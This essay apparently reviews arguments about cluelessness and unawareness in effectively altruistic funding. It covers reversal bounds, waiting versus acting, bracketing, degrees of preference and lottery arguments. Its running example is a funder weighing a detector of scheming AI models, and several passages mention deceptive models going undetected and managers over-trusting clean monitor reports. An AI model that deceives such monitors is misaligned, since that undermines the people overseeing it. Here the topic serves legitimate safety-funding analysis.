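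If the facts that decide the total effect can't be obtained, no research will settle it. A study could still settle part of it, such as whether a detector works on next year's models. The funder would then have to decide whether that is enough to act on.

### Unawareness as unfinished thinking

West (2026) offers a more hopeful account in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*. Suppose you know that people who give up beef partly replace it with meat from smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days suffering on factory farms for each calorie they provide. Someone then points out that a campaign against beef could increase suffering. You may well change your mind about the campaign without having learned any new facts. West concludes that much of what people call unawareness comes from not yet having thought through what they already know.

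People can estimate the limit of that kind of ignorance. Let v be a person's current estimate of how much better one action is than another, and suppose v is positive. Let V* be the estimate they would reach after unlimited reflection. West assumes that a rational person can't predict which way further thought will move their estimate, just as a funder can't expect new evidence to lower a probability on average.

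Now let R be the expected total of the squared changes still to come. Because the direction of the changes is unpredictable, R is also the variance of V* around v. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that a quantity with mean v and variance R has a chance of at most R/(R + v²) of being zero or less. Dividing the top and bottom by R gives

P(reversal) ≤ 1/(1 + v²/R)

The bound depends only on how large the estimate is compared with √R, the typical size of the movement still to come:

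| v/√R | Highest possible chance of a reversal | Chance if V* follows a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 2 | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.1% |

The top row applies to the programme with a best estimate of 10 and a standard deviation of 50, if reflection alone could resolve all of that uncertainty. The 96% bound is too loose to show whether a reversal is likely. In the bottom row, the funder can be at least 90% sure that more thinking wouldn't change the verdict, whatever the shape of the distribution.

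We can also put an upper bound on the value of further thinking. A reversal matters only to the extent that V* falls below zero, which it does by at most (√(R + v²) − v)/2 on average. If v is 10 and √R is 50, unlimited reflection could be worth up to 20.5 units. If v is still 10 but √R is 3.3, it could be worth at most about 0.3, so the funder should stop thinking and choose.

#### Estimating how much the estimate will still move

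R is unknown, so West estimates it from how the funder's estimate has moved so far. This turns DiGiovanni's evidence of past surprises into a measurement. Suppose, for example, that the estimate changed by 40, 20, 10 and then 5 units. Each squared change is a quarter of the one before, so if the pattern continues, the squares of all later changes will sum to about 8.3. If the current estimate is 10, the chance that its sign will reverse is then at most 8%.

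A surprise would undo this confidence. If the next change were −30, the estimate would fall to −20. For a funder who then expected one more change of the same size, the chance of another reversal could be as high as 69%.

The chess program Stockfish uses a similar principle. How long it searches depends partly on how often its preferred move has changed. In West's example, the preferred move changes in the 16th round of the search, so the program keeps searching. The move changes back in the 18th round. By the 20th, it has been the same for three rounds, so the program plays it.

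#### Whether the largest considerations come first

The funder's shrinking changes are reassuring only if no large change is still to come. West's most controversial assumption is that people tend to think first of the considerations they judge most important. For example, someone choosing between two AI safety projects will ask how fast each could finish and how useful the results would be long before they ask which project a friend would find cooler.

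West accepts that Bob might become an influential politician in five years, which could make his opinion the most important consideration. Given what the person knew, they were still right to leave Bob until last. The bound applies only to their own picture of the world, which may be mistaken.

That concession limits how useful the bound is to a funder. The bound measures how likely more thinking is to change the funder's mind, but someone whose mind is settled can still be badly wrong. A committee of AI researchers might run out of technical objections to the detector of scheming AI and, because they all think about technical problems, never ask how a company's managers would react to a clean report. Their estimates would settle and R would look small. Asking people from other fields to look for objections is a better check than asking the same committee to think for another month.

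Pedro Afonso made a related objection in the comments, that chess programs judge positions well because their developers trained them on huge numbers of games, and that they can fail badly in unfamiliar positions. West replied that the inequality holds for any distribution, but agreed that the estimate of R depends on past experience being a good guide. Buhler asked what would happen if a player couldn't see the opponent's pieces. The inequality would still be true, but the player could think through everything visible and still not know the best move.

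West acknowledges that his essay covers only the conclusions people could draw from information they already have. It doesn't account for facts they lack, whether or not anyone could obtain them. He also doesn't promise that the bound will be small. Someone who finds a new consideration every day that overturns their plans has a large R and should expect to stay confused.

West's account therefore addresses part of the first explanation, the missing theory, but not the other two. It still improves on a general suspicion that some undiscovered argument might change everything, because West asks how large the remaining movement is likely to be, and for some programmes it is small. The essay was one of 76 entries in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, and the judges shortlisted it but gave it no prize (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The three judges, one of whom was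 DiGiovanni, said that the competition had not significantly changed their minds.

### How often verdicts have reversed

Both sides need to know how often well-considered verdicts have turned out to be wrong. DiGiovanni argues that a history of reversals makes further reversals likely. In the *AMA*, West asked for the clearest example of people being confident that something was good, then learning of a consideration that made them confident it was bad.

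DiGiovanni thought this was a higher standard than the argument needs, but offered eating less beef as an example. Many people who cared about animals probably thought it was clearly good until they considered the smaller animals that people would eat instead. West replied that he had probably come across this argument in a 2007 post, and remembered discussing it at one of his first effective altruism conferences.

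A study could also settle the beef case. Suppose producing a given amount of beef causes one day of animal suffering, and producing the same number of calories from chicken causes 50 days. A campaign that persuades people to give up the beef does harm if they replace more than 2% of the calories with chicken. These numbers are invented, but researchers can measure what people eat. Once someone has pointed out that the effect depends on how much chicken people eat instead, an ordinary survey or trial could settle the sign, given a way to compare the suffering of cattle and chickens.

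The other main example is early advocacy about the dangers of AI, which may have encouraged people to found the companies now racing to build it. DiGiovanni believes most of those involved thought their work was robustly good. West disagreed and thought people had known that drawing attention to AI could be dangerous but had misjudged the size of the danger. Bostrom had coined the phrase "attention hazard" in 2011 for the danger of drawing attention to something harmful, and at a conference in 2015 someone told West that an early AI safety institute was doing net harm in this way.

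DiGiovanni replied that people gave the danger too little weight because they knew it only in outline and not the specific path it would take. This has some merit, since "our warnings might attract the wrong people" is much less vivid than a list of the companies they would found. But the reply makes the claim hard to test, because almost any misjudgement could count as unawareness of some detail. It also isn't settled that the advocacy did harm, and there is a similar dispute over learning from human feedback. The example is clearer evidence that people became less sure of a verdict than that the verdict reversed.

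Another participant thought that recent examples were the wrong place to look, because effective altruism is young and the trouble comes from consequences centuries away. The participant's example was gunpowder, which was developed by alchemists looking for eternal life. They could hardly have imagined modern warfare, and no study they could have commissioned would have revealed it. Someone else would probably have discovered gunpowder eventually, so their work only made it available some number of years sooner, and we don't know what difference that made.

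West thought such historical cases were less compelling than they first appear, partly because studies of how long past events affect later ones tend to find weaker effects than people imagine. He agreed that a lack of reversals so far doesn't rule out future ones. His impression was that people in effective altruism now discuss more precise versions of the ideas they discussed in 2016, with few large jumps. That could mean most of the important considerations are known, or that people have stopped looking.

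These cases can't give a rate of reversal, because the participants chose memorable ones and nobody has counted the verdicts that stayed the same. The argument over whether a surprise counts as unawareness or misjudgement matters less to a funder than how far the surprise moved the estimate. A grant-maker could record this by writing down its estimate for each programme before and after every review, and within a few years it would have better evidence than either side has now.

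### Four questions to ask before paying for more study

A funder can use the following questions to find out whether more study has a realistic chance of settling the sign. What result would change the choice? Who could obtain it? By when? And how far has past study of this kind moved the estimate? For three of the unknowns behind the detector of scheming AI, the first three answers might be:

| Unknown | Result that would change the choice | Who could obtain it | By when |
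|---|---|---|---|
| Does the detector have a serious blind spot? | It misses more than ten of 50 deceptive models that its developers have never seen | Outside testers | Within a year |
| Would a company trust it too much? | Staff drop other checks after the detector finds nothing | Researchers with access to the company | After one or two new models |
| Would people govern the next billion years worse than AI systems would? | None that the funder can name | Nobody | Never |

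The fourth question is meant to rule out studies that sound decisive but never are. The programme in the example has a best estimate of 10 units. If three earlier studies moved the estimate by 2, 4 and 3 units, a typical movement is about 3, and another study of the same kind is worth almost nothing, because the estimate would have to fall by more than 10 to change the choice. If they moved it by 20, 30 and 10 units, a typical movement is about 22, and the formula for the value of a study gives roughly 4.5 units, or $900,000 at the earlier rate. The figures should come from studies that the funder commissioned before knowing the results, because people remember the surprising ones.

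A small movement may mean that little remained to find, but it may also mean that the studies couldn't detect what mattered, as when an assessment passes both safe and dangerous models. The funder should check whether any of the studies could have produced an unfavorable result before treating their agreement as a reason for confidence.

Exploratory research has to be judged differently, because nobody can name in advance a consideration they haven't thought of. A funder who required researchers to do so would never fund this kind of work. The funder can still ask who will do the search, when it will end, and how often similar searches have changed a decision. If ten earlier searches changed none, the funder has a reason to keep the next one short or give it to people with a different background.

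If the funder can't say what result would settle the sign, who could produce it or when, and earlier research has rarely changed the estimate, postponing the decision does whatever harm the delay causes and will probably leave them with the same choice.

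## Choosing when no available study will settle the sign

Suppose the funder of the 70/30 programme waits a year for a study and the result is uninformative. If the delay has reduced the effect by a tenth, scaling is now worth 36 units instead of 40, and the funder faces the same choice as before. If they keep waiting for the same reason, scaling will be worth 32.4 units after the second year and 23.6 after the fifth.

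Funders rarely know in advance that a study will be useless. Suppose a study has probability q of working, and is right 80% of the time when it works. Otherwise it shows nothing, and the funder can tell it failed. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × (40 + 10q), which exceeds the 40 from scaling immediately only if q is above 44%. A funder who would otherwise drop the programme loses only the price of the study if it fails.

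Waiting can also be better when nobody learns anything, if the same money will achieve more later. A commenter on Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) gave the example of software projects that needed very large teams a few years ago but can now be attempted with a fraction of the resources. If a year's progress made the 70/30 programme 20% more effective, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 1.2 × 40, or 43.2 units. This holds only if the progress would happen whether or not the funder acts, because today's expensive work sometimes makes later work cheaper.

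### If the funder can't assign the 70%

These calculations all assume a 70% chance that the programme helps. A funder who accepts DiGiovanni's unawareness argument thinks that no exact probability is justified once we count every consequence. Suppose this funder can only put the chance somewhere between 40% and 80%. The expected value of scaling the programme is then between −20 and 60 units if it happens now, and between −18 and 54 units if it happens a year later. The delay loses 6 units if the chance is 80%, but saves 2 units if it is 40%, because the programme then does harm on average.

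This funder can't tell whether the delay is a loss or a gain. Since 0 lies inside both ranges, the earlier calculation gives them no reason to hurry, to wait or to drop the programme.

### Leaving the choice to better-informed successors

One response is to leave the decision to wiser successors, who could be future generations, a foundation's later staff or the funder in ten years' time. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that people who want to improve the far future but don't know how can pay for research, save their money for later, or try to prevent events that would irreversibly close off humanity's options, such as extinction or a permanent totalitarian regime. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom similarly recommended building up civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely instead of pursuing specific goals.

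Leaving the choice to successors works only if they know more than we do, care about the same things and can still act. Suppose that if all three conditions hold, they will know the sign of the 70/30 programme and can run it at full effect, which is worth 70 units on average. If any condition fails, the funder gets nothing. If each has a 90% chance of holding, given that the others do, the chance that all three hold is 73% and leaving the choice to successors is worth 51 units. If each has an 80% chance, leaving the choice is worth 36 units, and the funder should scale the programme now. For AI safety, the ability to act may be the condition least likely to hold, because a fund that opens in 20 years can't help if the decisive events happen in five.

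The case looks stronger for a programme the funder would otherwise drop. The version with 300 units of harm is worth −20 if the funder scales it now, so even a small chance that successors will learn the sign is better than nothing, as long as failure does no harm.

DiGiovanni disputed that condition in the comments on Vinding's essay, arguing that we understand the full consequences of any actual capacity-building strategy only very crudely. Those consequences probably include large side effects on events that fix the course of the future, so the strategy's sign is as uncertain as that of trying to influence those events directly. For example, a donor who saves might inspire others to save too, leaving an urgent project without money. Preserving humanity's options is valuable only if people will use them well, which is one of the things the funder was unsure about.

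Waiting may not be justified even if the funder's successors turn out wiser. Suppose that if the funder does nothing special now, they will later choose an action worth anywhere from −50 to 150 units. If they spend the intervening years on research, they will choose one worth between 5 and 20. The action they choose after the research helps on every reasonable view, but on some of those views they would have done much better without the research. By DiGiovanni's standard, the research is therefore neither better nor worse than doing nothing special.

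Vinding replies that large and uncertain side effects weaken the case for a strategy but don't eliminate it. He thinks past discoveries have overturned judgments about specific large projects more often than judgments about modest steps such as saving money and improving estimates. Those steps are valuable largely because they let people act on considerations nobody has thought of yet, so he thinks unawareness is partly a reason to take them. He addresses whether successors will care by citing studies that followed people over several years and found that their core values stayed fairly stable and their concern for others tended to increase with age.

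DiGiovanni answered that being able to act on new considerations doesn't help if the side effects still dominate. Neither of them has counted how often capacity-building has backfired. The studies of personal values are evidence about a donor who saves for their own later use, but they don't show what a foundation will want after its founders have gone.

### Agents that learn only by acting

Successors can know more only if someone learns in the meantime, and people learn some things only by acting. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) uses simulations to argue that this undermines the practical conclusion of the unawareness argument. dan.pandori posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026 and disclosed that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote all of it, including the argument, simulations and code. The model proposed several lines of criticism, and dan.pandori chose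 one, directed the work, read the code and reproduced the results.

In one model, an agent can try any of ten interventions or do nothing, and it chooses again at each of 500 steps. About half of the interventions do harm. Whenever the agent tries one, it gets a noisy reading of how much good that intervention does. Claude compared four kinds of agent over 300 runs:

| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
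|---|---|---|
| Precise | Holds exact probabilities and favours what looks best, with some experimentation | 661 |
| Free picker | Has a range of views and picks at random among the options that no other option clearly beats | 670 |
| Cautious | Has the same range of views but acts only if an intervention looks good on the most pessimistic one | 0 |
| Random | Picks any intervention | About 0 |

The gap between 661 and 670 is due to chance. An agent that knew the best intervention from the start would average about 770, so both did well. The cautious agent never acted in any run, because its most pessimistic view put every intervention below zero and it could only get the feedback to change that view by acting. The free picker started with the same views, but its random choices gave it data. At first it couldn't rank eleven options, including doing nothing, but by step 100 that number had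 fallen to fewer than two on average.

The cautious agent's failure follows from its rules, so running it 300 times adds no evidence. The free picker's success is more informative, because it shows that an agent can refuse to rank its options and still do well, as long as it still picks one. But in the model, the free picker gets hundreds of tries and prompt feedback on exactly what it cares about, and no mistake is ruinous. Picking at random would be a terrible policy if one of the ten interventions could end the run.

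In the next model, the agent gets no feedback. It chooses once between two actions, one of which does as much good as the other does harm. Claude had one agent follow a best guess about which was which and another toss a coin. Over 200,000 trials both averaged 0.001, which is indistinguishable from the 0 that an agent gets by abstaining. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases. But Claude made the guess independent of the truth, and part of the disagreement is whether our own guesses are. If the guess were right 51% of the time, for large and small effects alike, the agent would average about 0.016.

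In the last model, staying in a familiar field earns 1 unit per step. A single visit to an unfamiliar field shows the agent how it works. With probability p the field is favourable, and the agent can earn 2 units per step there. Otherwise the visit costs 50 units, plus the 1 unit the agent would have earned at home, and the agent goes back. Over T steps, exploring is better than staying when

p × T > (1 − p) × 51

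| Number of steps (T) | Exploring is better if p is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 84% |
| 50 | 51% |
| 100 | 34% |
| 250 | 17% |
| 500 | 9% |

An agent that can only narrow p to between 15% and 90% can still choose. Over 500 steps, exploring comes out about 32 units ahead even when p is 15%, so it is better at every value of p the agent considers reasonable. Claude concluded that people can sometimes rank long-term policies even when they can't rank single acts.

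DiGiovanni made three replies. The first is that the unawareness argument never recommended inaction. It implies that impartial altruists have no reason to favour any option over any other, including doing nothing, though they can still choose for other reasons. The second is that the exploring agent needs to become aware of all the considerations that could change the sign, not just some new ones. The third is that we don't know T. When p is 15%, exploring for 100 steps loses 28 units on average, so an agent that thinks T could be anywhere from 100 to 500 again has no verdict.

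dan.pandori accepted that the argument doesn't favour inaction. On the other points, dan.pandori thought they disagreed about the facts, namely how clueless people are about the long term and how hard that is to fix, and asked what DiGiovanni could see tomorrow that would show we can know the long-term consequences of our actions. The second reply does the most damage to the model as a guide for funders. A funder who tries out the detector of scheming AI will learn about blind spots and managers' habits, but the trial won't reveal whether people or AI systems would govern the distant future better. For programmes judged over a few decades, the exploring agent is a fairer comparison.

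### Acting on a best guess

Suppose the funder has to choose without more evidence. The programme's expected value could still be anywhere from −60 to 140 units, because its effect on who governs in the long run is unknown.

The funder could settle on a probability that this effect is good. At 50%, they would scale the programme. One argument for this is that people who refuse to rank their options can end up worse off by their own standards. Suppose someone offers the funder a grant that adds 5 units to the programme. They turn it down and drop the programme, which is permissible because they can't rank dropping it against scaling it with the grant. They then change their minds and scale the programme without the grant, which is permissible for the same reason. On every view, they end up 5 units worse off than if they had accepted the grant and scaled the programme.

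DiGiovanni answers that this argument assumes people should ignore how they reached a choice, and that this assumption is less plausible than the claim that some options can't be ranked. A funder could avoid the loss by remembering the grant they turned down.

The main objection to a best guess is that it is arbitrary. If the funder had guessed 47% instead of 50%, the programme would be worth −20 and they would drop it. DiGiovanni adds that someone who relies on best guesses about all consequences can't leave out the strange ones. They should look for interventions that still seem good after they include as many far-fetched considerations as possible.

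Crisford's *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026) discusses a more pragmatic defence, which is that if the unawareness argument is right, we have no good reason to choose one action over another, so we may as well assume it is wrong. Crisford finds DiGiovanni's reply partly convincing. The reply is that if impartial altruism favours no action, other moral reasons should decide, and someone who acts on a best guess anyway may override them.

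### Setting aside the effects that nobody can weigh

Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, develop the common-sense idea that people should base a choice on the consequences they can weigh and leave out, or "bracket", the rest. For the 70/30 programme, the funder would bracket the long-run effect, count the 40 units and scale the programme. Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours causes with near-term benefits over attempts to improve the far future. A funder who wanted the detector mainly to help people living centuries from now would have to set aside their main reason for paying for it.

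Bracketing has two versions, which can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a policy will either give Ann 10 units and cost Bob 5, or give Bob 10 and cost Ann 5, and nobody has any idea which. It will certainly cost Carl 1 unit. In bottom-up bracketing, the funder considers each person separately. The policy could be good or bad for Ann and for Bob, so the funder sets them both aside and rejects the policy because it harms Carl. In top-down bracketing, the funder looks for the largest group for which the overall effect is clearly good or bad. The three people together gain 4 units either way, so the funder accepts the policy.

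The bottom-up verdict looks like a mistake, since the policy does more good than harm in every possible case, but *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends it. According to DiGiovanni's summary as a judge of the August 2026 critiques competition, the essay's central claim is that reasons to help come from individual people. Carl has a clear complaint and nobody else does, so it is hard to see why the total across people should override his complaint.

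The essay shared second place, and Aldred and Tremlett published the judges' comments. DiGiovanni became more sympathetic to the bottom-up version, but doubted that it would help anyone decide. A donation to a bednet charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so bracketing person by person still leaves verdicts we can't combine. Another judge, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, pointed out that the result depends on how we refer to people. If we invent a name for whoever would have 20 units of welfare under one option, the other option can be certain to be worse for that person, even though we don't know who they are.

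Both versions can also produce circular rankings, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Kollin and colleagues argue that people who use bracketing can still avoid a series of choices that leaves them worse off. A commenter on Clifton's forum post *Bracketing cluelessness* noted that bracketing can also set aside the value of information. This is a problem for a funder deciding whether to pay for research, because even an excellent study of the programme's long-run effect would then have no value in the decision.

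### Comparing options by degrees

Vinding thinks the problem comes from the rule that one option is better than another only if it is better on every reasonable view. Suppose an action would at best save a group of people from a lifetime of torture and at worst add a nanosecond to their torture. Under this rule, the action is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, because one pessimistic view is enough to keep it from counting as better.

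He proposes that one option can be better than another to a degree. For a comparison with doing nothing, one simple measure is

D = (lowest value + highest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

whenever the range includes both good and harm. D runs from −1, where the action is bad on every view, to 1, where it is good on every view. For the 70/30 programme it is (−60 + 140)/200, or 0.4. An extra 5 units of benefit would raise it to 0.45, whereas under the strict rule the extra benefit would change nothing. A funder could then bet on the programme in proportion to how strong the case for it is. Vinding himself would put money first into research that improves such estimates and into flexible resources.

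The measure depends only on the two ends of the range, and those are the figures the funder is least sure of. If the lowest reasonable chance of a good long-run effect were 41% instead of 45%, the programme's lowest expected value would be −140 and D would fall to zero. Clifton, the third judge, thought that in practice the boundaries are too fuzzy to say even that one option is better to some degree. Mogensen was unsure what a degree of preference means, because whether to prefer A to B seems to be a yes-or-no question.

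Clifton had another objection, to the way Vinding compares two actions by the midpoints of their ranges. Adding the same background consequences to both can reverse the verdict. Vinding worked through an example with four views:

| | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | View 4 | Midpoint of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
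| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Programme A has the higher midpoint if the background is left out, and programme B does if it is included, even though the funder's choice doesn't affect the background. Vinding replied that this may not be a defect, that the midpoint is only one possible measure, and that its oddities are less bad than the torture case. But a funder can't easily follow a rule that lets unrelated events elsewhere change which programme looks better.

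### Ruling out options that are best on no view

The winning essay was Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026). Thornley accepts that the funder may have a range of views and considers what follows when there are more than two options. Suppose you have no idea whether some statement is true, so that any probability from under 1% to over 99% is reasonable. Of your three options, the first saves 100 people if the statement is true, the second saves 100 people if it is false, and the third saves one person for certain.

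Neither bet beats saving one person on every view, so on DiGiovanni's account you have no reason to prefer either bet to it. But saving one person isn't the best option on any view, because one of the bets always does better. Tossing a coin to decide which bet to take saves 50 people on average whatever the probability, so it beats saving one person on every view. Thornley shows that whenever an option is best on no view, some lottery over other options beats it on every view. Impartial altruists can therefore say that some options are worse than others, contrary to DiGiovanni's conclusion. Thornley recommends avoiding those options and choosing one that is uniquely best on at least one view.

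This partly answers the funder who could only put the programme's chance of helping between 40% and 80%. Suppose they are considering spending 2 units on a study they know will be uninformative, then scaling the programme a year later. They could instead hold a lottery today with a 90% chance of scaling the programme at once and a 10% chance of dropping it. Since a year's delay loses a tenth of the effect, the lottery has the same expected effect as waiting and saves the 2 units. The lottery is therefore better whatever the programme's chance of helping, so the funder can rule out the study without knowing whether the programme helps or harms.

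That reasoning assumes the range covers everything that matters. If waiting has its own unknown side effects, the comparison may no longer give the same result on every view. It also doesn't settle whether to scale or drop the intervention, because scaling is best if the chance of helping is above 50%, dropping is best if it is below, and Thornley's rule permits both.

It can also be hard to tell which options aren't best on any view. Thornley proposed testing an action by comparing it with slightly different ones. Nobody could conclude by reflection alone that giving $5 to a charity is better than giving $4.99 and also better than giving $5.01, so giving $5 seemed not to be best on any view. A commenter pointed out that giving $5 might be no worse than giving the other amounts even if it isn't better, and Thornley conceded that the test doesn't work. The remaining test is whether reflection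 could lead you to judge the action at least as good as every alternative, which Thornley admits is much harder to apply.

Clifton called the argument "really neat" but wasn't persuaded, because being best on one view is weak support for an action that may be terrible on another. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one view but terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Clifton also doubted that anyone has to prefer a coin-flip lottery to an option when they don't prefer either of the lottery's prizes to that option, because they would lose the preference as soon as the coin landed.

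### Deciding on other moral grounds

DiGiovanni thinks that people who are clueless about the total consequences of their actions still have reasons to act, such as rules against dishonesty and virtues like compassion. A laboratory that can't tell whether its tool for detecting scheming AI will improve the next thousand years can still refuse to advertise it as proof of safety. A government can still protect the people it has promised to protect.

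These reasons often don't apply to the funder's choice. Honesty limits what a laboratory may claim about the detector, but it doesn't determine whether to build one or how much to spend on it. A special duty to people alive today gives more guidance, although it may lead the funder to leave AI safety for work whose benefits are easier to see.

The funder also has to decide how to combine these reasons with impartial altruism. If they ignore any moral view that doesn't settle the choice and rely on the others, the answer can depend on how they divide the views up. If they treat impartial altruism and a duty to people alive today as separate views, they set impartial altruism aside and act on the duty. If they merge the two into one view that adds up everything they care about, the unknown long-run effects may keep that view from settling the choice too.

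A funder might make a grant because they have weighed all the consequences and expect the work to do good, or because they have no idea whether a wiser version of themselves would approve but have been offered nothing better. DiGiovanni thinks a funder in the second position should admit it, because they will then be readier to change course when a better option appears.
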